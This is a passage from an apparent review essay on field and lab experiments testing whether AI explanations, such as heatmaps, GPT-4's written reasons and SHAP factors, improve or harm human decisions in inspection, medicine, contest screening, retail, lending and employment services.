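| Okay (wrong) | None | 15 | 43.1% | 50.9% |

Accurate boxes almost eliminated errors, while misplaced boxes nearly doubled them. The other differences could be due to chance. The effects were smaller in the first experiment, which had easier faults. Errors there fell from 19.3% to 5.0% with accurate boxes and rose from 17.2% to 27.4% with misplaced ones.

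Eye tracking showed how the misplaced boxes caused errors. Participants who saw one spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without boxes. They looked at the real fault in 54% of these trials, compared with 75% without boxes. Many seem to have checked the box, found nothing wrong there and concluded that the whole mould was fine.

Müller and colleagues doubt that this was over-reliance. The AI's message was correct, so anyone who had accepted it blindly would have answered correctly. Participants rejected correct advice because the evidence offered for it was wrong, which is under-reliance. They treated whether the mould had a fault and whether the fault was inside the box as the same question.

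Checking only the marked spot works well for false alarms. When the AI reported a fault in an intact mould, participants with boxes decided a second faster than those without and made no more errors. The Siemens workers could have dismissed false alarms in the same way. But a worker who does this will also approve a defective board whenever the heatmap marks the wrong component. Staff could learn to search the rest of the image when the highlighted area shows no fault, although this would use up some of the time the highlight was meant to save.

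Across all trials in the second experiment, the boxes still cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5% because most were accurate. If the error rates in the table stayed the same, more than half the boxes on faulty moulds would have to be misplaced before the boxes caused more errors than they prevented. In practice, people would probably start to ignore the boxes long before that. The participants were not trained inspectors, and two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, far more than in most factories.

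### Explanations of a biased medical model

A heatmap could also expose an AI that bases its predictions on the wrong features, which is partly why regulators have called for explanations. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this idea in 13 US states with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, rather than radiologists.

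The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Without AI, 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. They then saw predictions from a standard model for three patients and from a systematically biased one for three others. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations of the predictions.

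| | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations restored only about 2 of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval is consistent with a moderate benefit, but even with explanations, clinicians were much less accurate than when they worked alone.

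The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A heatmap shows only which area mattered, not how the model used it. A clinician who sees colour over a patient's bones may not realise that the model has used bone density as a sign of age, and age as a sign of disease. A circuit-board inspector doesn't have this problem, because she only needs to see whether the marked component is faulty.

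Explanations of the standard model raised accuracy by 1.5 points, much less than in either of Senoner and colleagues' experiments. Senoner and colleagues suggest the biased explanations may have made clinicians trust all the explanations less. If so, a tool that sometimes highlights irrelevant areas could also lose part of the benefit of its good heatmaps.

### Do explanations make people abandon right answers?

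Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied one kind of harm, in which people drop a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They asked 200 people on Prolific to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. All participants saw an AI's answer, and 102 of them also saw how much different features of the car had contributed to it. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time, no better than chance.

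On average, each participant dropped about one right answer for a wrong one. The paper explains these mistakes with a chain of effects. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the result. People with these beliefs dropped more right answers. But among people who considered the AI equally competent and equally responsible, those who found it more transparent dropped fewer right answers.

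The experiment gives only weak evidence that seeing explanations caused people to abandon right answers. The correlation between the two was 0.105, so explanations accounted for about 1% of the variation between people, and a correlation that small could easily arise by chance in a sample of 200. The later links in the chain are stronger, but they involve beliefs that the researchers measured in a survey after the task rather than assigned at random. People who had often followed the AI may therefore have rated it as competent to justify what they had done.

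### Reviews of the evidence

Müller, who led the chocolate experiments, has also reviewed the research on saliency maps. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found 68 studies that measured their effect on how well people do a task. Of these, 47 compared people who had the maps with people who had no explanation:

| Effect of saliency maps | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|
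| Benefit | 26 (55%) |
| No effect | 33 (70%) |
| Harm | 14 (30%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because many studies found different effects in different conditions, as the chocolate experiments did. These counts don't show how large the effects were, and a weak study counts as much as a strong one. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. Just six recruited experts in the task, so Senoner and colleagues' experiments add evidence that was scarce.

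Heatmaps helped more often when people had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its answer or finding a bias in it, than when they had to judge the image, as inspectors and radiologists do. Maps usually helped only when the AI was right in tasks about the image, and only when it was wrong in tasks about the AI. The radiologists' results fit this pattern, but the factory workers' don't, because their heatmaps also helped them overrule wrong predictions. The abstract of the published version, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), no longer mentions this pattern and states only that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results. The method of producing the maps made little difference.

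*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis, combined 33 studies to estimate how much explanations in general improve accuracy on tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. People who had an AI with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 better than people who had the AI without explanations (0.01 to 0.16). The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies from person to person. If it is about 10 percentage points, meaning most people score within 10 points of the average, explanations add slightly less than one point.

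The gains in Senoner and colleagues' experiments were far larger, at roughly 1.0 standard deviation for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists, judging by the reported standard errors. A likely reason is that most of the work was finding the defect, and an accurate heatmap showed where it was. A person who is told why an AI expects a borrower to default still has much more to judge. The workers' expertise probably doesn't explain the difference, since people on Mechanical Turk gained almost as much from the same heatmaps.

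Even the average gain of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's *risk of bias*, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result, and found that weaker studies reported larger benefits:

| Risk of bias | Gain from adding explanations to AI |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The gain in the low-risk studies could be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07, which is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

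Haag also compared types of explanation. Those that show which features or areas mattered, including heatmaps, had an average effect of 0.11. The effect was 0.07 for similar examples from the AI's data and −0.02 for *counterfactuals*, which show what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. These differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than its type, but the meta-analysis did not test this. It also could not test whether the accuracy of the AI or of its explanations made a difference, because most of the studies did not report the necessary measures or were too similar to compare.

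## Written reasons for AI recommendations in an innovation contest

Haag's meta-analysis covers tasks in which each answer is either right or wrong. Many decisions at work are less clear-cut. Staff who choose which grant applications or business ideas to consider further must weigh facts against opinions, and they may never learn whether a rejected idea would have worked. An inspector can compare a highlighted component with a picture of a faultless one, but these staff have no similar reference for judging whether an idea is original enough.

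*The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment on decisions made with AI recommendations at MIT Solve, which runs yearly contests for social ventures with up to $1 million in funding. They have revised the paper twice since this first version, published in 2024, and the versions differ on whether recommendations with written reasons improved decisions.

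### The screening task

The experiment used 48 submissions to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Screeners did the first stage of judging, deciding whether each submission was good enough to advance. They used a standard set of criteria, some objective and some subjective.

Of the 228 screeners, 72 counted as experts because they were employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve, and the other 156 were community screeners. The experts therefore knew the contest, but not necessarily medicine.

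The researchers had GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, recommend passing or failing each submission and name the criteria behind each fail. They then compared three conditions:

- no AI
- GPT-4's recommendation alone
- GPT-4's recommendation with written reasons

Each screener worked in two of these conditions, chosen at random, on a random selection of submissions. The screeners made 3,002 decisions in total, or about 13 per screener and 63 per submission.

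The reasons did not show how GPT-4 had reached its verdict. Lane and colleagues point out that a language model produces both its verdict and its reasons by predicting text, so they treat the reasons as plausible accounts that fit the verdict.

The researchers judged the quality of screeners' decisions by comparing them with the views of a panel of four human experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the 2026 version by the technology firm Okoone. A *false positive* is a submission that a screener passed but the panel would have failed, and a *false negative* is one that a screener failed but the panel would have passed.

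### How often screeners agreed with GPT-4

Okoone reports that screeners without AI reached the same verdict as GPT-4 in 54% of decisions, compared with about 75% in each of the AI conditions. So in 100 decisions, people working alone would have disagreed with GPT-4 46 times, and seeing its recommendation must have changed at least 21 of those verdicts, or nearly half. Okoone also gives an overall acceptance rate of 67% for GPT-4's recommendations, but this is close to the average of all three conditions, so it probably includes people who never saw a recommendation.

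*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, reports that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to align with its recommendations. The figure is probably in percentage points, because a 19% increase from 54% would give only 64%, well short of the 75% that Okoone reports. Pan, a software engineer, also reads it as percentage points in the blog post *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem*, and adds that written reasons raised agreement by another 5 points.

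The reasons mattered mostly when GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on subjective criteria. In the 2024 version, screeners followed that advice 12 percentage points more often if they also saw the reasons for it. Reasons made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a submission or failing it on objective criteria. Experts, who knew the contest, reacted in much the same way as community screeners.

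### Passing and failing

Both kinds of AI help made screeners stricter. In the 2024 version, screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission than those without it. This increase doesn't show that they judged submissions better, because the extra ones they failed may not have deserved rejection. *The Future of Decision-Making*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, nevertheless summarises it as evidence that AI made evaluators "more discerning", and calls the written reasons particularly effective because people followed them more often.

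The 2025 version also found that alignment rose most when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Okoone reports that the researchers connect this to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejecting an idea also commits nobody to anything, so it is easier to justify when the facts are uncertain. Another, simpler reason may be that GPT-4 named the criteria a submission had failed. This gave the screener a specific objection to adopt, and one serious objection is enough to reject a submission.

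Judges at the next stage can still turn down a weak submission that a screener passes, but nobody looks again at a strong one that a screener fails. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, which describes a screening tool the organisation later developed with the same universities, calls wrongly passing a submission the safer error.

### Three versions of the results

| Version | Agreement with GPT-4 | Quality of decisions |
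|---|---|---|
| 2024 working paper | Reasons raised it by 12 points for fails on subjective criteria | Not among the main findings |
| 2025 conference paper | AI raised it by 19%, especially for rejections | Better than unaided screening with either kind of AI help; reasons added nothing |
| 2026 version | Reasons raised it further, especially for rejections | Better with recommendations alone, but not with reasons |

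In the 2024 version, the researchers mainly studied whether people followed the AI and how this depended on the type of criterion. In later versions, they also studied whether people were right to follow it. By 2026 they were separating false positives from false negatives, which showed the harm from written reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes their finding that reasons "substantially" increased false negatives. Okoone adds that reasons reduced false positives.

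Both the 2025 and 2026 versions report that adding reasons to a recommendation did not improve decisions. The 2025 version reports that people who saw recommendations with reasons did better than people with no AI, while the 2026 version reports an improvement only for people who saw recommendations without reasons.

A small change in the analysis could produce this difference. Suppose that recommendations alone raise accuracy by 6 points over unaided screening, recommendations with reasons raise it by 4, and each estimate has a margin of error of 5 points. Only the first gain is statistically significant, but the 2-point gap between the two gains could easily be due to chance. If a revised analysis lowered the second gain from 6 points to 4, the paper's conclusion about reasons would change.

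Some press coverage goes further than the quoted results. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, an excerpt from a Computerworld report, reports that people did better without a reason for the AI's decision. Showing this would require a significant difference between the two AI conditions, not just a significant gain in one and none in the other. The safer conclusion is that the reasons did not help overall and led screeners to reject more of the good submissions.

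### More agreement without better decisions

An example with invented numbers shows how reasons can raise agreement without raising quality. Suppose GPT-4 recommends rejecting 60 submissions, of which the expert panel would have rejected 40 and passed 20.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right rejections followed (of 40) | 32 | 37 |
| Wrong rejections followed (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
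| Agreement with GPT-4 | 40 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| False positives | 8 | 3 |
| False negatives | 8 | 14 |
| Right decisions | 44 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

Screeners agree with GPT-4 in 11 more cases when they see its reasons, but make one fewer right decision. They let through five fewer weak submissions but reject six more good ones. If rejecting a good submission counts as three times as bad as letting a weak one through, the weighted total of errors rises from 32 to 45.

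The same shift could be worthwhile if the costs were different. Okoone reports that the researchers see a possible use for written reasons in fraud detection and quality control, where a company may prefer staff to err on the side of caution. A company can't tell whether the shift is worthwhile from an overall accuracy rate, which hardly changes in this example.

The researchers call a decision a *productive override* when a person correctly departs from a wrong AI recommendation. In the example, screeners make 12 productive overrides when the AI gives no written reasons and 6 when it does. Schemmer and colleagues' measure of relative self-reliance is similar, but it requires people to record an answer before they see the AI's advice. Productive overrides also include decisions by people who had no view before reading the advice.

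### Does a coherent story replace checking?

The 2026 version attributes the loss of productive overrides to written reasons "substituting persuasive text for independent verification" (quoted in Wright). A screener who sees only "Fail" has to look through the submission to find out why, while one who also reads a fluent paragraph already has an answer and may feel that she understands the submission well enough to move on. She then judges whether the recommendation is right by how coherent the paragraph is. A working paper by Lane and Boussioux (2025), which has the same title as the conference version, links this to the high mental load of rapid screening.

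MIT Solve's experience with its later tool suggests that coherent reasons are not a reliable sign of a sound recommendation. When the AI and human reviewers both failed a submission, the reviewers considered at least one of the AI's stated failure reasons wrong 53% of the time. They judged 63% of its written rationales clear and accurate enough to share with applicants. An AI can therefore reach an acceptable verdict for partly mistaken reasons, and convincing reasons are little evidence that the verdict is right.

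The experiment supports some parts of this explanation better than others. Because the researchers assigned the written reasons at random, the rise in compliance is good evidence that seeing reasons makes people more likely to follow the AI. If the reasons had mainly given screeners useful facts they had overlooked, their decisions should also have improved, but they did not. Fluent explanations had a similar effect on the medical students, who moved towards explained advice whether it was right or wrong.

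The evidence about coherence itself is weaker. The 2025 version reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 more often when its reasons were more persuasive and more consistent across criteria. But nobody assigned persuasive and unpersuasive reasons at random. A language model can more easily make a persuasive and consistent case against a submission with obvious faults, and people would be more likely to reject that submission anyway. Screeners without AI judged the same 48 submissions, so this can be checked. If they also rejected the submissions with the most persuasive case against them, those submissions' faults would explain at least part of the pattern. A stronger test would give some screeners a well-written version and others a badly written version of the same reasons.

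The role of time pressure is also an inference, because the three conditions varied the help people received but not how fast they had to work. The experiment therefore can't show whether people with more time would have resisted the reasons. According to Okoone, the researchers suggest testing later stages of judging, when fewer submissions remain and evaluators have more information.

In the 2024 version, which recorded mouse clicks, screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's recommendations to fail a submission on objective criteria were more likely to override them, especially when they also saw reasons. This seems to contradict the idea that reasons stop people from checking, but the finding concerns objective criteria, where a screener can compare a stated reason with the submission and find it false. It also counts both correct and incorrect overrides. And screeners who already doubted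 a recommendation may have clicked more to look for grounds to reject it, in which case the clicking didn't cause the override.

According to Okoone, the researchers propose changing the display so that the AI gives reasons both for and against a submission, discloses its uncertainty when that uncertainty passes a fixed threshold, or explicitly invites disagreement. The MIT Solve experiment did not test any of these changes.

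### Four experts as the standard

The experiment shows whether screeners moved closer to the opinion of a four-person expert panel, but not whether the ventures they picked went on to improve anyone's health. Lane and colleagues note that the quality of creative work can be hard to measure even after someone has carried it out.

Random errors by the panel would make the differences between conditions look smaller but would not reverse them. If the panel misjudged 20% of submissions, a true gap of 10 points in accuracy would appear as a gap of about 6. Errors that the panel shared with GPT-4 would be more serious. If both favoured polished, conventional proposals, screeners who followed GPT-4 would seem to decide better even when it led them to reject a more original idea. This is a concern because the 2025 version reports some evidence that written reasons may lead people to reject unconventional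 submissions with high potential.

MIT Solve's later audit shows that human reviewers can be wrong too. Its staff checked 80 submissions that the new tool had passed or failed, and human reviewers agreed with the tool on 70 of them. Of the other ten, the tool had passed eight that the reviewers failed and had failed two that they passed. When staff looked at those two again, they decided that the tool had been wrong about one and the reviewers about the other.

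The number of submissions also limits the results. The finding about false negatives depends on the submissions that the panel would have passed, and the loss of productive overrides on rejections depends on the subset of these that GPT-4 recommended failing. If that subset contained eight submissions, the result would rest on GPT-4's paragraphs about eight ventures. About 63 decisions per submission show precisely how people reacted to these 48, but in another contest GPT-4 might have made different mistakes and given more or less convincing arguments for them.

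### Reasons written by newer models

GPT-4 is far behind current models. A newer model would probably make fewer wrong recommendations, so screeners who follow it too readily would reject fewer good submissions. But its written reasons for the remaining wrong recommendations might be more persuasive.

There is strong evidence that current models are persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did, even when the experts had prepared and could win £1,000 bonuses. In one test, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

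The AI's advantage came largely from how much information it could supply and how quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A screener reads one short rationale and doesn't talk to the AI, so much of this advantage may not carry over to a tool like MIT Solve's.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin offer a closer comparison in *Who's Aligned to Whom*. They had 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Four of the choices in the analysis had two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

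Participants chose the AI agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. More than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

So people with relevant expertise can defer heavily to a newer system on matters of judgement, perhaps without noticing. But both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the experiment measures influence rather than over-reliance. It also had no group whose agent stated a preference without arguing for it. Some participants may have been willing to accept any reasonable suggestion, as many of MIT Solve's screeners were when they saw GPT-4's verdict without reasons.

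## Explained and unexplained algorithms in retail, lending and employment services

In retail, lending and employment services, later events often show whether a decision was right: a shop runs out of a handbag, a borrower defaults, or a jobseeker is still unemployed a year later. Researchers could compare the decisions of MIT Solve's screeners only with a panel's opinions. Field experiments in all three sectors have tested how employees' decisions change when they can see how an algorithm reaches its recommendations. Loan evaluators seem to have used this information to catch the algorithm's errors, but employees at a fashion company and an employment service made worse decisions when they had it.

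### A readable rule and an opaque model at Tapestry

Tapestry is a New York fashion company that owned Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman at the time of the experiment. Its planners decide which products to send to each store, and how many. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared how planners used two algorithms that recommended quantities, in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Each algorithm provided recommendations for half the decisions, according to Brown's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

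| | Readable rule | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Weighted average of past sales | Patterns found in the data |
| Sales history | 3 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Other data | None | Promotions, holidays and other information |
| Can planners follow the calculation? | Yes | No |

A planner can redo the rule's calculation by hand, whereas the machine-learning model would give her a number without a calculation. Suppose the rule weights the last three weeks' sales at 50%, 30% and 20%, starting with the most recent, and a store sold 12, 8 and 5 bags in those weeks. The rule recommends 6 + 2.4 + 1 = 9.4, or about 9 bags. If that seems too many, the planner can trace it to last week's 12 sales. She may remember a street festival near the store, decide that those sales were a fluke, and send 6 bags.

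Planners accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often than the rule's. When they overrode the rule, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue. Brown does not report the size of these differences.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten planners, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. When the rule made a surprising recommendation, planners tried to explain it, often by making up a story that linked the sales figures to the result. They used that story as a reason to overrule the recommendation. The researchers call this *overconfident troubleshooting*, because the planners believed they understood the process better than they did.

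Planners could not do this with the machine-learning model, but they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. The researchers call this *social proofing*. People who are unsure what to do often follow others who seem to know more, and the planners faced a lot of uncertainty in their decisions.

The interviews are useful evidence of how planners thought about the two tools. But the researchers conducted them to explain a result they already had, so overconfident troubleshooting is a plausible explanation that the experiment didn't test.

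### Readability was not the only difference at Tapestry

The machine-learning model used more data than the rule, so planners may have preferred it simply because it was better. A planner who knows that a holiday is coming has a good reason to overrule an average of the last three weeks' sales.

DeStefano and colleagues describe the two algorithms as performing similarly. Brown reports more specifically that overruling the rule led to worse results in situations where the two algorithms performed similarly. This comparison is sensible because if both recommendations would have worked equally well and the store still did worse with the rule, the planner's changes are the likely cause.

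It shows that the overrides did harm, but not that planners made them because the rule was readable. A planner who has seen the rule fail before holidays may distrust it in ordinary weeks too, when it works as well as the other model. She would then be overriding it because of its record, and would have done the same if she had never seen the formula.

The colleagues' involvement is another possible cause. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to a combination of this involvement and the model's opacity. Other evidence suggests that involvement alone could matter. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in *Management Science*, describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2025) in which people estimated the prices of Airbnb rentals. Participants followed an algorithm's advice more when the researchers presented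 it as incorporating human expertise, especially if they received fixed pay.

The Tapestry experiment gives a company some reason to prefer an opaque model that staff helped to build over a simple rule. But because it compared two whole packages, it can't show whether adding explanations to the opaque model would have made planners reject it more. A cleaner experiment would give all planners the machine-learning model, show an explanation to a random half, and separately vary whether they hear about their colleagues' role in building it.

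#### Overrides that pay

Overrides can also help retailers. The same overview describes a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at a US car parts chain. Letting people adjust the forecasts that went into the chain's inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The gain was largest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. One would expect human knowledge to be most useful for products with little sales history, because the algorithm has little data to learn from.

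It is difficult to override an algorithm only when one has information the algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights in every case. A planner who always weights the two equally will rely too little on her own prediction when she alone knows that the road outside a store is about to close, and too much on it in a normal week. In three experiments on predicting demand, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced this problem.

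Tapestry's planners knew which inputs the rule used, but they still overruled it and got worse results. Perhaps a list of inputs mainly shows people what the algorithm leaves out, while a complete formula also helps them make up reasons why it must be wrong. No experiment at Tapestry has compared showing planners the inputs with showing them the full formula.

Zara, another fashion retailer, tried a different kind of transparency. IESE Business School describes a study of seven Zara sales campaigns in which managers received price recommendations from a computer system. Most managers were more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had too many to check. Zara then changed its dashboards to give managers easier-to-interpret feedback on the revenue they had achieved. The managers who used to override the system most began to follow it more. The new dashboards helped managers judge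 whether their own decisions had worked, which they couldn't learn from the formula for a recommendation.

### Loan evaluators with long files and explanations

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators had about each applicant, whether the algorithm decided alone or with a person, and whether that person saw an explanation of the algorithm's prediction.

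| What the evaluators had | Result compared with the algorithm alone |
|---|---|
| A large amount of information, no explanation | No added value |
| An explanation, without the large amount of information | No added value |
| Both | Significantly lower default rate |

Lu and Zhang argue that combining an explanation with a long file makes evaluators rethink the case. The explanation draws attention to one feature of the applicant, and the evaluator connects it with others she had overlooked. Suppose the algorithm counts a recent change of address against an applicant. An evaluator with a short file can only accept or ignore this, but one with a long file may notice that the applicant moved in the same month she started a better-paid job, so the move is no sign of trouble. According to the paper, this rethinking made predictions more accurate and narrowed gaps between men and women.

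The pattern in the table is weaker evidence for this account than it seems. As with the MIT Solve results, a significant gain in only one condition doesn't show that this condition differs significantly from the others.

A lower default rate isn't always good for a lender. Suppose an algorithm approves 800 applicants, of whom 80, or 10%, would default. An evaluator then refuses 100 of them, including 20 who would have defaulted. The default rate falls to 60 in 700, or 8.6%, but she also turns away 80 people who would have repaid. Whether the lender gains depends on how much it loses on a default and earns on a good loan, as with the break-even score in the experiment on threshold signals.

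### Which disagreements improve loan decisions

A closely related field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), gives more detail on approvals. Evaluators worked with an algorithm under four conditions, with either limited or rich information and with or without the algorithm's reasons.

The algorithm was highly accurate, so following it was usually the right choice. In an interview with Arizona State University, Lu said the gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Evaluators who saw its reasons did not disagree with it much more often, but their overrides were more selective and more likely to be right. Evaluators working with the algorithm refused fewer people who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who went on to default. Overall approval standards did not change, so the improvement in this experiment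 did not come from refusing more people.

Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Suppose an algorithm gets 900 of 1,000 applications right. An evaluator who makes 40 overrides, 30 of them on the algorithm's errors, ends with 920 right decisions. If she makes 200 overrides and corrects 60 errors, she also reverses 140 right decisions and ends with 820, which is 80 fewer than the algorithm alone.

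Wang and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed more with the algorithm when their way of deciding differed from the algorithm's, but this did not improve the joint decisions. They improved when evaluators noticed *algorithm self-contradiction*, where the reasons behind a recommendation seemed inconsistent. In a hypothetical case, the algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant while most of the factors it lists count in her favour. Evaluators were more likely to override such recommendations, and their overrides were more often right.

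The researchers chose which evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons, but not which cases contained contradictions. An algorithm may be less accurate in those cases because they are unusual. Contradictions would still be a useful warning, but a lender might not need its evaluators to find them, since software could flag such cases and send them to a person for review.

#### How far the two lending papers agree

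Lu and Zhang found that people added value only when they had both an explanation and a lot of information. Wang and colleagues found that evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone, and *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that this was true in all four conditions. The findings may differ because Lu and Zhang's main result concerns the default rate, whereas Wang and colleagues looked at the value of the joint decision, which wrongful refusals can also reduce.

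The papers share two authors, a research grant, and the same information and explanation treatments. They may draw on the same fieldwork, so they should not count as two independent confirmations that explanations help lenders.

Evidence from the Chinese small-business lender whose officers interview borrowers gives some outside support for the role of information. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* finds that these officers add more to loan profits, beyond the AI's recommendations, when they collect and use more *soft information*, such as interview impressions that do not fit into a database. They add less when their own interests conflict with the lender's. The study analyzes the lender's records rather than running an experiment, so officers may have collected more information on loans where they could already see a way to help.

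### Counsellors who disagreed with a reason

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) studied a public employment service in the European Union. When someone registers as unemployed, a counsellor there must assess their risk of long-term unemployment (involuntary unemployment of a year or more). The researchers trained a model to predict each jobseeker's risk as a score and a rating of low, medium or high.

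The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres. In three of them, 77 counsellors saw only the score and the rating. In the other three, 79 counsellors also saw six reasons for the rating. The reasons came from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the characteristics that went into it. For a high rating, they were the six characteristics that had raised the jobseeker's risk most. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it with their own, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

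#### How the researchers found a conflicting belief

Wan and colleagues studied the counsellors who saw no explanations to find out where people and the model disagreed. They compared the characteristics associated with high ratings from the model with those associated with counsellors raising or lowering its ratings. College education stood out because the model gave college-educated jobseekers higher risk ratings than others with similar characteristics, while counsellors tended to lower the ratings of college-educated jobseekers. The researchers concluded that counsellors believed a degree protects people from long-term unemployment.

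The researchers inferred this belief from the group's decisions as a whole and did not ask the counsellors about it. Some counsellors may have lowered graduates' ratings for other reasons, such as a strong impression in the interview.

#### What happened to accuracy

The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated high-risk. The researchers worked out which of these would have listed college education as a reason if the counsellor had been in the group with explanations. This allowed them to compare similar cases in the two groups. Adding up the coefficients in their regressions gives these differences in accuracy between counsellors with explanations and those without:

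| Cases the model rated high-risk | College education not among the reasons | College education among the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | −3.5 points | −13.9 points |
| Counsellor kept the rating | −2.4 points | −7.3 points |
| Counsellor changed the rating | +2.3 points | −19.2 points |

Counsellors given explanations were slightly less accurate than those without them, even when college education was not on the list. When it was, the gap grew by 10.4 points, and most of that increase came from cases in which counsellors changed the rating.

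Counsellors who saw no explanations seem to have been fairly selective about which graduates' ratings they lowered. When the explanation would not have listed college education, their accuracy was 43 points lower if they changed a high rating than if they kept it. When it would have listed college education, the difference was 16 points. For counsellors who saw the explanations, the difference was 39 points when college education was not listed and 28 points when it was.

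Wan and colleagues' theory could explain this. They argue that a reason that contradicts a person's beliefs draws attention away from everything else. A counsellor who sees "college education" listed as a risk may be so sure this is wrong that she overlooks the jobseeker's age and months out of work. Without the list, she might have weighed all three. The figures for kept and changed ratings can't prove this, however, because the explanations may have altered which ratings counsellors changed, and the different mix of cases could account for some of the difference in accuracy.

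The effect on confidence was smaller than the paper's wording suggests. Wan and colleagues report that showing college education raised counsellors' confidence when they kept the rating and lowered it when they changed it. In their coefficients, counsellors who kept it were 0.17 points more confident on the five-point scale than those without explanations, and counsellors who changed it were only 0.06 points less confident. Those who changed the rating were therefore nearly as confident, even though their accuracy was 19 points lower.

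An earlier paper from the same team, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), reports that explanations in a field experiment led to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. People also resist unexplained advice that contradicts their experience. Liu and colleagues (2023), included in the *Management Science* overview, found that drivers on a ride-hailing platform were less likely to follow an algorithm to a location if their past results there, or the movements of other drivers, suggested it was a poor choice.

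#### Six job centres are very few

The paper reports the extra 10.4-point loss as highly significant (p < 0.001), which probably overstates the evidence. The researchers assigned explanations to job centres rather than to individual counsellors. Counsellors in one centre share managers, habits and a local job market, yet the reported margins of error are about as small as they would be if all 5,728 decisions were independent.

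There are only 20 ways to choose which three of the six centres receive explanations. Even if explanations had no effect, the chosen centres would be the worst three in one of those 20 cases, so a test that treated each centre as a single unit could not produce a result as strong as the one the paper reports. One centre also handled more than 60% of the registrations in the comparison group, so anything unusual about it would affect the results.

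The 10.4-point figure is less vulnerable to such differences because it compares two kinds of cases within the same centres. It could still arise if graduates in particular, rather than jobseekers in general, were harder to assess at some centres.

The result may also depend on timing, because many of these jobseekers were looking for work during the Covid-19 pandemic. If jobs were unusually scarce, more of the model's high-risk predictions would have come true than in a normal year, so lowering a rating would more often have been a mistake. Wan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period of the trial, and accept that in other circumstances counsellors' beliefs might contain useful information that the model lacks.

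### Why reasons helped lenders more than planners or counsellors

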